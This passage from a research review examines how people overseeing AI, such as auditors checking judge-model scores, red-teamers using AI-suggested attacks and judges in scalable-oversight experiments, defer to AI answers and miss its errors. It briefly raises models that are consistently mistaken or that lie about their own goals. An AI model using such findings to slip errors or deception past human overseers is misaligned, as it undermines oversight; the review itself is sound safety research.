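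Paying people for accuracy did not eliminate automation bias. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, which had no meaningful effect. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for scoring at least 80%. On sentences that the assistant misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the assistant's verdicts and reasoning still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters working alone.

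In the DeepMind experiments, every form of AI help made raters slower than they were without it. Search results added the most time, and quotations also added a lot. The safest form of help in that study was therefore among the slowest, which could make it hard to adopt in an audit with thousands of transcripts.

Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. Beck and colleagues found that participants caught 82% of wrong figures that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the rules for reporting emissions to recognise the error. Many of a judge model's mistakes, such as confusing sabotage with incompetence, are likely to be of this harder kind. A test that planted only obvious errors would therefore overestimate how well auditors review the judge's verdicts.

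Beck and colleagues could not include a group that did the task without suggestions, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Their experiment therefore cannot show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

### Strict and lenient mistakes

Reviewers may also treat a wrong verdict differently depending on whether it is too harsh or too lenient. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The list made the right grade easy to work out. The suggested grade was three points too low for teachers who saw an exercise with four correct answers, and three points too high for those who saw one with only one correct answer. The researchers told each teacher, at random,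 that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, and asked the teacher to give their own grade.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair one by an average of 1.58 points if the suggestion was labeled as an AI's and 1.38 points if it was labeled as a colleague's. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics increases the difference between the two labels from 0.20 points, or about 14%, to 0.30 points, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague's, and did not differ significantly.

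The label therefore mattered less than the wrong grade itself. Teachers left much of the error uncorrected regardless of who had supposedly made it, and they corrected less of it when the grade was too lenient. This looks like anchoring, but no teachers graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some may have thought that the student deserved a grade closer to 5.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the effect of the AI label by saying that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh. This makes it hard to see why they would defer to the AI more. Goulas and colleagues describe their analysis of teachers' perceptions as suggestive rather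 than causal.

In an audit, a score that wrongly flags a benign model is the equivalent of a harsh grade. If auditors react as these teachers did, they will be somewhat more likely to let such a score stand when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague. The AI label may sway them less when a score wrongly clears a model, but that score could still leave the larger error in the final judgement.

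### Skill at the task and confidence in AI

Expertise can mean skill at the task or knowledge of AI, and the evidence on the two differs. Practice improved the judgement of DeepMind's raters, and experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed fewer wrong ratings than inexperienced ones, but both groups were still misled by some of the assistant's mistakes. Familiarity with AI may make people more accepting of its verdicts.

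Beck and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to AI a week before their experiment, and 1,230 of those people went on to do the task. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than participants with more favourable views of AI, but they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion improved accuracy in this task because four of the seven figures were wrong, and sceptics might lose their advantage with an assistant that was right 95% of the time. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the result.

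In the Greek experiment, the AI label significantly increased deference to harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among teachers who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" but advises caution because the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. On average, teachers said they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students, yet they corrected its harsh grades less than a colleague's.

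Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who probably think more highly of AI than most people, will miss errors when they evaluate automated systems. Their experiment didn't include AI researchers, and professional auditors may have learned from experience how such systems fail. Still, an auditor who reviews a judge model's scores usually sees a verdict with reasons, has to do extra work to dispute it, and is comfortable with AI. Each of these conditions was associated with accepting more wrong answers in at least one of the experiments.

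For auditors who are already good at reading transcripts, an assistant may be more useful for choosing cases than for judging them. In DeepMind's later wave, practised raters gained nothing from the assistant's evidence and did worse with its full output, but routing cases by confidence still made the whole process more accurate than either the assistant or the raters alone. An overseer can check for false alarms by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, as Bowman did, and can check uncertain cases by reading those on which the judge model's verdicts vary from run to run. To find problems that the model confidently missed, the overseer also has to read some transcripts with consistently low scores.

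## Using hypotheses and test cases that an AI proposes

An assistant that proposes the hypotheses and test cases influences which faults overseers look for. Reading more transcripts cannot reveal a fault that no test case was likely to trigger. The assistant's suggestions can widen the search by giving overseers ideas they would not have had, but they can also narrow it if overseers stop thinking of their own tests or write new ones that resemble the assistant's. The flight-planning experiments found both patterns.

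Suppose four auditors working alone each test three kinds of failure and together cover ten. With an AI assistant, each tests five kinds, but all four test the same five, so the team covers half as many as before. Researchers therefore need to count the kinds of failure tested by the whole group as well as by each person, although the two counts are the same for a single auditor like Bowman.

Neither count shows whether people copied the assistant. Researchers can check for copying by measuring how closely the tests people write resemble the suggestions. They also need to compare these with tests from people who never saw the suggestions, because some ideas are obvious enough for anyone to think of.

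### An audit of a shopping chatbot

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, measured breadth both per person and across a group. They asked 71 university students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing, to find failures in a chatbot that recommends products. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

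The help came from three AI agents. A Scenario Generator proposed three test cases at a time, each with an attack strategy and a reason for trying it. In one example, a shopper asks which supplements could replace medication that their mother can't afford. Students could send a suggestion, edit it or write their own. A Detector then read the conversation and flagged possible failures, and a Report Generator drafted a report for the student to review. The agents and the chatbot all ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

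| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of students' rates | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all tests | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 51 of 310 (16.5%) |
| Attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Students who tried a given strategy (median) | 10 | 21.5 |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI than without it, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes in either session.

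With AI, students tried an average of 32% more strategies and 24% more product categories, but the small increase in types of failure was not statistically significant. Some of the extra variety came from students running 25% more tests with AI, and some came from the Scenario Generator's instructions, which required a different strategy for each of its three suggestions.

The group as a whole could not have reached a new category with AI, because students working without AI had already tried every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' list. The Scenario Generator used the same list of strategies, so the measure could not count a newly invented one.

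Real audit teams are much smaller than 71 people. If ten of the 71 students tried a strategy, a random team of five would include at least one of them about 54% of the time. If 21 or 22 tried it, the chance rises to about 85%. The assistant could therefore help a small team cover known strategies, even though it added none to the full group's list.

In the assisted session, 33 students used only generated tests, 21 used none, and 17 mixed generated tests with their own. Nearly half wrote no tests themselves, although novices with only 12 minutes had good reason to accept help. In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the Scenario Generator helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, and ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective.

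Six students described anchoring on the AI's suggestions. One recalled that after using a few, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." The true number may be higher, because the survey didn't ask about anchoring directly and people can be anchored without noticing. Park and colleagues did not measure how closely students' own tests resembled the suggestions, so the study can't show how common anchoring was.

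### What counted as a successful attack

GPT-5.2 read each student's comments and final report to determine whether the student had concluded that the attack succeeded. Nobody independently judged whether the chatbot had failed. In the assisted session, an AI Report Generator drafted the reports using the Detector's verdict, and students submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing them. The Detector's verdict could therefore be recorded as the student's conclusion.

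Park and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in success rates may partly reflect how students interpreted the chatbot's replies. They suggest asking experts to judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

Another reason for caution is that tests students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9%) than in the unassisted one (4.4%). Generated tests succeeded 19.1% of the time, which was not significantly higher than 12.9%. Something other than the quality of the generated tests therefore seems to have raised the success rate.

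Students may have learned better tactics from the suggestions, or the Detector may have helped them notice real failures. The Detector may also have led them to label acceptable replies as failures, which would be automation bias. The experiment can't separate these explanations because students received all three agents together. The students who wrote their own tests despite having AI help may also have been more skilled than the rest.

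The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted tests (88.7%), far more than the 51 that counted as successful attacks. Park and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their published prompts suggest a reason. The Detector had to decide whether a conversation contained a "vulnerability" in any of eight categories, with no minimum severity. One category was overconfidence, and the chatbot had instructions to give clear, direct recommendations, so even an ordinary reply might qualify. GPT-5.2 had only to decide whether the student thought the chatbot had given in to the attack or handled it properly. Some students complained about false alarms, and one said that the Detector "wanted to over report".

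On the flagged tests, students recorded the same failure category as the Detector 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. The categories matched on 264 tests, but at most 51 of those counted as successes. On the other 213 or more, the student recorded the Detector's category but did not, according to GPT-5.2, conclude that the attack had worked, which doesn't fit with near-total deference.

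GPT-5.2 may have missed some failures that students had accepted. But students may also have used the category to record what they were testing for. A student who sent a prompt to test safety would probably choose "safety" whatever the Detector wrote. Severity ratings in the unassisted session show a similar mismatch, with 35 tests rated high or critical but only 11 successes.

The researchers also planted no mistakes and had no record of which flags were correct, so we can't calculate a rate of over-reliance from the 96%. The unedited reports aren't clear evidence of over-reliance either, because those drafts may have needed no changes. One student did admit that when the AI helped, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

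The severity ratings are better evidence that the agents influenced the record. With AI, students rated 43% of tests high or critical, compared with 14% without it. They may have run more dangerous tests, recognised danger more often or adopted the Detector's exaggerated ratings. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could run the Detector on the unassisted conversations and see how often students agree with it when they haven't seen its output.

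### Experts with an AI's list of topics

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labelled transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India, assigning each paragraph topics from an agreed list of 20. Each expert labelled one transcript from scratch and another with GPT-4's suggested labels in view.

Experts' chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they had not seen its labels and 71.5% when they had. The increase ranged from 9 to 48 points across the four transcripts. Experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels. The suggestions clearly influenced them, which Choi and colleagues call anchoring. But the task had no answer key, so some of the changes may have been improvements, such as when an expert accepted a suitable topic they would have overlooked.

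The experts had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage, a task closer to proposing hypotheses. Two of them started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, and the other two started without suggestions. The unaided pair produced a combined list of 27 topics, while the aided pair produced 12.

Much of that gap comes from how the pairs combined their lists. The unaided experts individually found 14 and 21 topics, eight of them in common, and kept all 27. The aided experts found 14 and 12, with six in common, and cut the combined 20 to 12. The remaining gap, between 27 and 20 topics found, could easily reflect individual differences, since there were only two people on each side.

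The aided experts mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding new ones, much as the contractors who used CriticGPT deleted its comments more often than they added their own. Yet GPT-4 had missed five topics that all four experts later agreed to include. Four of the five took up only about 6% of the interviews or less. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly in the final discussion. An auditor who only edits the assistant's list could likewise miss a rare but important fault.

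### Tests that fit the auditor's hypothesis

People can also narrow a search themselves by asking an AI for tests that support what they already suspect. An early example comes from AdaTest++, a tool in which auditors described the tests they wanted and a language model wrote them. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six practitioners at a technology company use it for half an hour each. Three audited a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three audited a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, the same model that wrote the tests.

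The language model generated 80% of the failures found in the first audit and 64% in the second. Some of its suggestions led to new lines of investigation. One user noticed by chance that the bot sometimes repeated a question as its answer, and began collecting other examples.

Users also showed confirmation bias. Two users who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic ignored the tests it passed. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, so the user could not tell whether the program reacted to the mention of Mormons or to the hostile content.

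In the first audit, users saved an average of 24 tests that the model passed and 27.6 that it failed. In the second, they saved slightly more passed tests than failed ones. The researchers had asked them to find failures, which gave them a reason to ignore passes. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the tool made confirmation bias worse.

An assistant that can write dozens of tests for any hunch could still strengthen this bias by making supporting examples easy to collect. An auditor who keeps only a model's ten wrong answers to arithmetic questions can't tell whether it got ten others right or a thousand, and so can't estimate its error rate.

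### Copying suggestions or building on them

Later tools suggest more parts of the audit, including what to look for. *Vipera* (2025) describes a tool for auditing image generators. In its study, 24 people, mostly students, examined Stable Diffusion XL, spending 15 minutes with each of three versions of the tool, starting with one that made no suggestions. With AI suggestions, people tried more prompts and checked the images against more criteria, such as a person's gender or whether a doctor wears a stethoscope. The AI wrote 78% to 87% of the criteria but only 51% to 62% of the prompts, so people left the choice of criteria to the AI more often than the choice of prompts.

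People bookmarked an average of 1.2 findings per prompt without AI suggestions, and 0.8 or 0.9 with them. The AI's ideas may have been less productive, or people may have been too busy exploring to record what they saw. They may also have run out of easy findings, because everyone used the version without suggestions first. One expert auditor valued that order, saying that if the suggestions had come first, "I would probably just rely on AI guidance" and miss what the images themselves showed.

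*Vipera* also has some evidence that people accepted results they had reason to doubt. The tool used an AI to label the images, and many participants noticed that it made mistakes. Only about half of them tried to correct the labels or asked for new ones, and many ended up trusting wrong results. The study didn't count how many errors reached the final reports.

People with more experience may find it easier to build on a suggestion without copying it. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool for red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model to expose its weaknesses. The user invents a character, and an AI rewrites test prompts to suit that character and suggests further changes. Eleven practitioners tried the tool, and at least five said a suggestion made them think of something it had not mentioned. For example, one saw a suggestion to emphasise the character's technical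 skill and decided to emphasise urgency at work instead.

In the same study, participants who made more edits to the AI's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). Working on a suggestion may therefore be more useful than collecting new ones. But participants may have kept editing because an attack looked promising, and 11 people are too few to settle the question. All of them had practised without the tool first, so the study can't show how much the tool widened their search.

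*Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) offers some evidence about how widely a group's test cases vary when AI helps write them. Eighteen professional red-teamers at Apple used Amplio, a tool that displays existing test prompts on a map and helps people write variations to fill the gaps. All 18 used at least one of its suggested instructions for changing a prompt, and eight also wrote their own. Different people's additions generally landed in different parts of the map, though one participant found the AI's sentences repetitive. However, each person chose which prompts to start from, which alone could have kept their additions apart, and no one did the task without suggestions.

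### Whether people converge on the same ideas

Evidence from other fields suggests that AI can make people's ideas more alike even when it improves each person's work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which ChatGPT helped people produce ideas that raters considered more creative. In the most extreme result, from a toy design task, only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. The review also cites a study of 52,000 chess players, whose play improved with AI feedback while their opening moves became more similar.

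One cause may be that the suggestions are too alike. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas using five language models and five agent frameworks. The ideas were more alike than human-written papers in the same research areas, and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. Tang and Yang didn't test what happens when scientists use such ideas, and scientists might choose the unusual ones or combine them in new ways. In an audit, the equivalent risk is that an assistant mostly proposes variations on well-known failures. One of four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed was similarly concerned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages".

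Varying the AI assistant may help keep people's ideas diverse. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that people who received ideas from deliberately varied AI personas did not produce more uniform work than people without AI. An earlier and larger study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a loss of diversity when the AI was not varied in this way. The newer study was small and was presented as a proof of concept. An organisation could also vary the instructions it gives the assistant, since Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found in simulations with AI attackers that the wording affected how many attacks succeeded.

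Auditors who share a tool may run similar tests for the same reason. If several teams start from the 170 or so seed instructions supplied with *Inspect Petri*, their audits may overlap heavily, and a clean result from all of them would be weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers could measure the overlap by implanting several faults in a model, giving some teams the seeds and asking others to write their own, then comparing which faults each group finds.

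## Researching a claim after seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who already knows the AI's answer can still investigate the question independently by searching the web, reading the raw transcripts or questioning the model. But they may stop too early, look only where the AI pointed, or read mixed evidence as support for the AI's answer. More time would help with the first problem, but not necessarily with the other two.

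### Stopping early

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people search when an AI can answer them directly. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 90 people to choose the better SUV for a delivery business from each of five pairs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

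The researchers included the Toyota 4Runner in the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, while the task required the figure with the seats folded down.

| Measure | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |

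The AI tool halved the time people took and did not reduce their accuracy on the first four pairs. On the last pair, its users did 46 points worse than people with a search engine. This is a large over-reliance effect measured against a proper baseline, but it comes from a single question that the researchers chose to make the model fail.

Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 30 made only one query about the last pair of vehicles. Twenty-three of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle, and the other seven received a right answer and chose correctly. Eleven people made at least four queries, and all of them chose correctly. They had received accurate answers throughout, probably because they asked simpler questions, so their extra queries did not correct any wrong answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a particular vehicle or measurement. Users of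 the AI tool rated their results as reliable as search-engine users rated theirs, so those who were misled seem not to have noticed.

A second experiment, with 120 people, suggests that people stop researching partly because nothing prompts them to continue. On the difficult pair, 26% of participants chose correctly when the tool displayed all its figures in plain text, 53% when it highlighted low-confidence figures in red, and 58% when it also highlighted high-confidence figures in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red figure and asked again. But the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about that pair, so asking again was very likely to produce the right answer. The highlighting also couldn't have warned anyone about the model's high-confidence mistakes.

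*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge the accuracy of AI answers when they also have outside evidence. Its 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. Three were accurate, three contained a plausible falsehood, such as that swallowed chewing gum can often block the intestines, and three were plainly false. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results for each question, and some had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

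Search results lowered the average rating of subtly false answers from 3.66 to about 3.4, and of plainly false ones from 3.01 to about 2.6. People who ran their own searches were no better at spotting false answers than people who saw ready-made results, but they were more confident in their judgements overall. The average rating of subtly false answers stayed above the midpoint of the scale even though the check was easy, with about 91% of the search results containing a correct answer. An auditor who doubts a verdict about a new model has no web page to consult, and would have to gather evidence from transcripts or new tests.

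### Questioning the model

Early evidence suggested that people could get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone scored 57%, the model scored 66% with the best automated prompting, and people using the model scored 75%. On questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

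These results come from only eight people. The researchers hired ten but left out the best performer on each task, who had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked, whereas an overseer usually gets no such feedback.

Participants reported that it helped to ask for specific facts, or to reset the conversation and ask again to see whether the model contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

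A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. The model also scored 57% when the researchers asked it each question directly. If people accept its answer whenever they don't know their own, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions, their score is

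0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which matches the observed 75% without anyone having judged the model's arguments at all. The calculation is generous to the strategy, because the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. But it shows why the result might not last. Once a model knows everything its overseer knows, this strategy does no better than accepting every answer.

People probably asked more about questions they found difficult, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the extra questions helped, so the reanalysis doesn't show that cross-examining the model was useless. But cross-examination doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants had little relevant knowledge of their own and the length of the conversation made no difference. On that task, participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, so they could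 check its claims against a source it hadn't written.

### An experiment with questions people couldn't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects where people's own knowledge would be of little use: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 participants received four two-choice questions. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, questioned the model without using the web, then revised their estimates. They knew the model was usually right, and the researchers gave them the tactics that had seemed to help in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

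Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but it would have been 75% if they had accepted every answer the model gave when asked directly. They did show some discernment, moving about half as far towards the model's original answer when it was wrong (0.80) as when it was right (1.51), measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds they gave that answer).

The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer when asked. In 40, or about a fifth of all the wrong cases, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Most of the rest were lucky slips or cases where the participant learned nothing useful. The overall accuracy implies that participants also failed to reach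 the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's original answer was right, so they lost more by doubting the model than they gained.

Looking for contradictions may also stop working as models improve. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would fail against a model that is consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the study found no significant overall benefit. Their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate, because people who confidently defer to a model score well when it is right three-quarters of the time.

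The finding about wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis. The debate condition in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment had no detectable effect on human raters. Recchia and colleagues cite a similar pattern in work by Kenton and colleagues (2024), where seeing both sides helped judges when the overseen model was wrong, but those judges were language models, so the result is weak evidence about people.

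### Twenty minutes of web research

In *open consultancy*, a model argues for the answer it favours and a person judges whether to accept it. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to Fabien Roger (2024), whose version also trains the model to argue convincingly. Their main experiment left out that training, so it may understate how persuasive such a model could be.

The participants were 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $840. The questions came from the same four fields, with translation replacing grammar in the Lojban set. For each question, participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, moved the slider again, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question on the web before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong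 on 12, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The task in one item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. GPT-4 chose A, explaining that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Of its six research questions, the two marked high priority were about the exact meanings of those words. The two marked medium priority were about whether the phrases for "At the funeral, I" and "can only" were correct, and the two marked low priority were about idioms and other possible wordings.

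A screen recording shows that one participant searched for both words and found a Lojban dictionary. The dictionary defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, which supports GPT-4's choice, and that choice appears to have been correct. Using the AI's answer to guide the research was a good way to settle the question in this case.

The medium-priority questions could have misled participants. Both options contain the same words for "At the funeral, I" and "can only", so confirming those phrases doesn't help distinguish A from B. A participant who checked them would have found that GPT-4 was right about two more things, and might have become more confident in its choice without any evidence for it.

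Each participant spent up to about 16 hours on research. Across all 48 questions, those who saw only GPT-4's answers scored 74% on average, and those who also received its research questions scored 73%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research would have scored 75%.

Participants' own research moved their estimates towards the correct answer on average, mainly because it made them surer of GPT-4's answers, most of which were right. But they also became surer of its wrong answers, first after reading its reasoning and again after researching the question.

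Three participants described researching questions that the AI had answered incorrectly. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another struggled with a legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A third checked the AI's answer by working through its research questions and found that the results agreed with it.

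### Whether this was confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute participants' growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. But becoming more confident after finding no contradiction may have been reasonable, because the lack of one is some evidence that an answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to expose an error.

Suppose someone thinks an AI's answer is 75% likely to be right. A search would turn up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, because of misleading sources, for 2% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise their confidence only to about 79%, while finding one should lower it to about 23%. Across wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 68%, because the large drops outweigh the more frequent small rises.

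Evidence should, on average, lower the log-odds of a false answer for anyone who correctly judges how likely each finding would be if the answer were true or false. In the experiment, however, the log-odds of GPT-4's wrong answers rose after research. Confirmation bias would explain this if participants gave too much weight to irrelevant confirmations, or to not finding contradictions that they were unlikely to find anyway. Students in the life-support simulation made a related mistake when they opened readings that contradicted the aid but didn't take them in.

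Another explanation is that the evidence was misleading. GPT-4 was trained on much of the same web that participants searched, and a page that contributed to a wrong answer from the model could also mislead a person with no legal or medical training. The 12 questions with wrong answers might include unusually many for which such pages exist. Participants could then have weighed the evidence sensibly and still become more confident in the wrong answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer, and check whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

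Experts reviewed the research questions that GPT-4 wrote for its 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth. The share was 10 of 18 for surgery and 4 of 18 for Lojban. Among the questions GPT-4 marked as high priority, the share was 55%. The low quality of the questions helps explain why they brought no benefit, but it doesn't fully explain why participants became more confident in wrong answers, because those who never received the questions did too.

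The instructions may have contributed. In the first of two waves, the researchers told participants who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying claims in the AI's answer, which directed their attention back to those claims. Participants with the research questions scored 72% in that wave and those without them scored 74%, a small but statistically significant difference. In the second wave, the researchers dropped the instruction and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Those with the research questions no longer scored lower, but participants still became more confident in wrong answers after research.

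Recchia and colleagues say that confirmation bias may be weaker when experts judge the answers or when the answers are easier to check, as most were in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested. The models date from 2023, and a current one would probably suggest better ways to check its work.

### The ten people who had no AI

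Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who researched the same 48 questions on the web without seeing AI answers. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as both groups that saw them. On this evidence, GPT-4's answers neither helped nor harmed overall accuracy.

Ten people are too few to be sure of that. Their scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also recruited them separately from the randomised groups. The papers report only their overall accuracy, not their accuracy on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance.

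Scores varied more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the 106 who saw the AI's answers. The standard deviation was 12 points without AI, 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers, and 6 for those who also had its research questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106.

If the AI's answers made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, there would be a less than 1% chance that the two highest of the 116 scores both came from this group of ten. This calculation is only suggestive because it tests a pattern noticed after the fact. But the pattern fits the idea that people given answers from a model that is right 75% of the time tend to score near 75% themselves, whether they would have done better or worse alone. The mammography reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues provides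 tentative evidence of a similar effect, as computer marks on difficult cases harmed the performance of the most skilled readers most.

It isn't clear what the two best researchers did differently. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of their searches, hoping it would learn to investigate as they had. GPT-4o did no better with the trained model's simulated searches as evidence than when asked the questions directly.

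An organisation that audits AI models could therefore miss a real loss if it looks only at average accuracy. If it shows every overseer the assistant's verdict before they investigate, its weakest overseers may improve while its best ones stop finding faults that nobody else would have found. The second effect could matter more, because an audit team needs only one person to notice a serious fault.

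### Guessing the answer without seeing it

Hiding the assistant's verdict may not be enough, because overseers can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this an *implicit consultancy* effect. In their example, a judge must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The judge knows what the model would say, knows that it is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. The judge could therefore favour the model's answer before any oversight method begins.

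The idea is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, because everyone in the AI groups could see or ask for the model's answer. A guessed answer might influence people less than a detailed argument, since it gives them no specific claims to confirm. It might also be harder to resist, because people may not realise they are relying on it. A model's reliability on ordinary questions is poor evidence of its honesty, since a model could answer questions about contract law correctly and still lie about its own goals.

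Researchers could test for the effect by giving judges questions without the model's answers. They could tell some of the judges that a highly accurate model had already answered, and ask them to guess its answer before starting their research. If these judges then became more confident in their guesses whether or not they were right, while judges who weren't told about the model did not, merely expecting an AI's answer would be enough to bias an investigation.

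It is also unclear how to help judges who know the model's answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a scalable oversight method had outperformed open consultancy.

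## How accepted AI suggestions distort the results about an AI

When a doctor accepts wrong advice about a diagnosis, researchers can still count the mistake later by checking the diagnosis against the patient's biopsy result, which the advice doesn't affect. In AI evaluation, the overseer's verdict is often itself the standard for what counts as correct. Developers score a model by how often people agree with its answers, train later models on those people's labels, and cite their judgements when deciding whether to release a model. If an overseer accepts an error from the assistant, that error is recorded as a correct answer. If the assistant and the target are the same model, or tend to make the same mistakes, those errors also make the target look better than it is.

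### Labels from people who saw the AI's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's score improves when the people who write the answer key have seen its answers. They recruited 410 annotators online, who made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. For each excerpt, annotators chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal.

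Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them applied it. One group saw no suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers then scored the model using each group's labels as the answer key.

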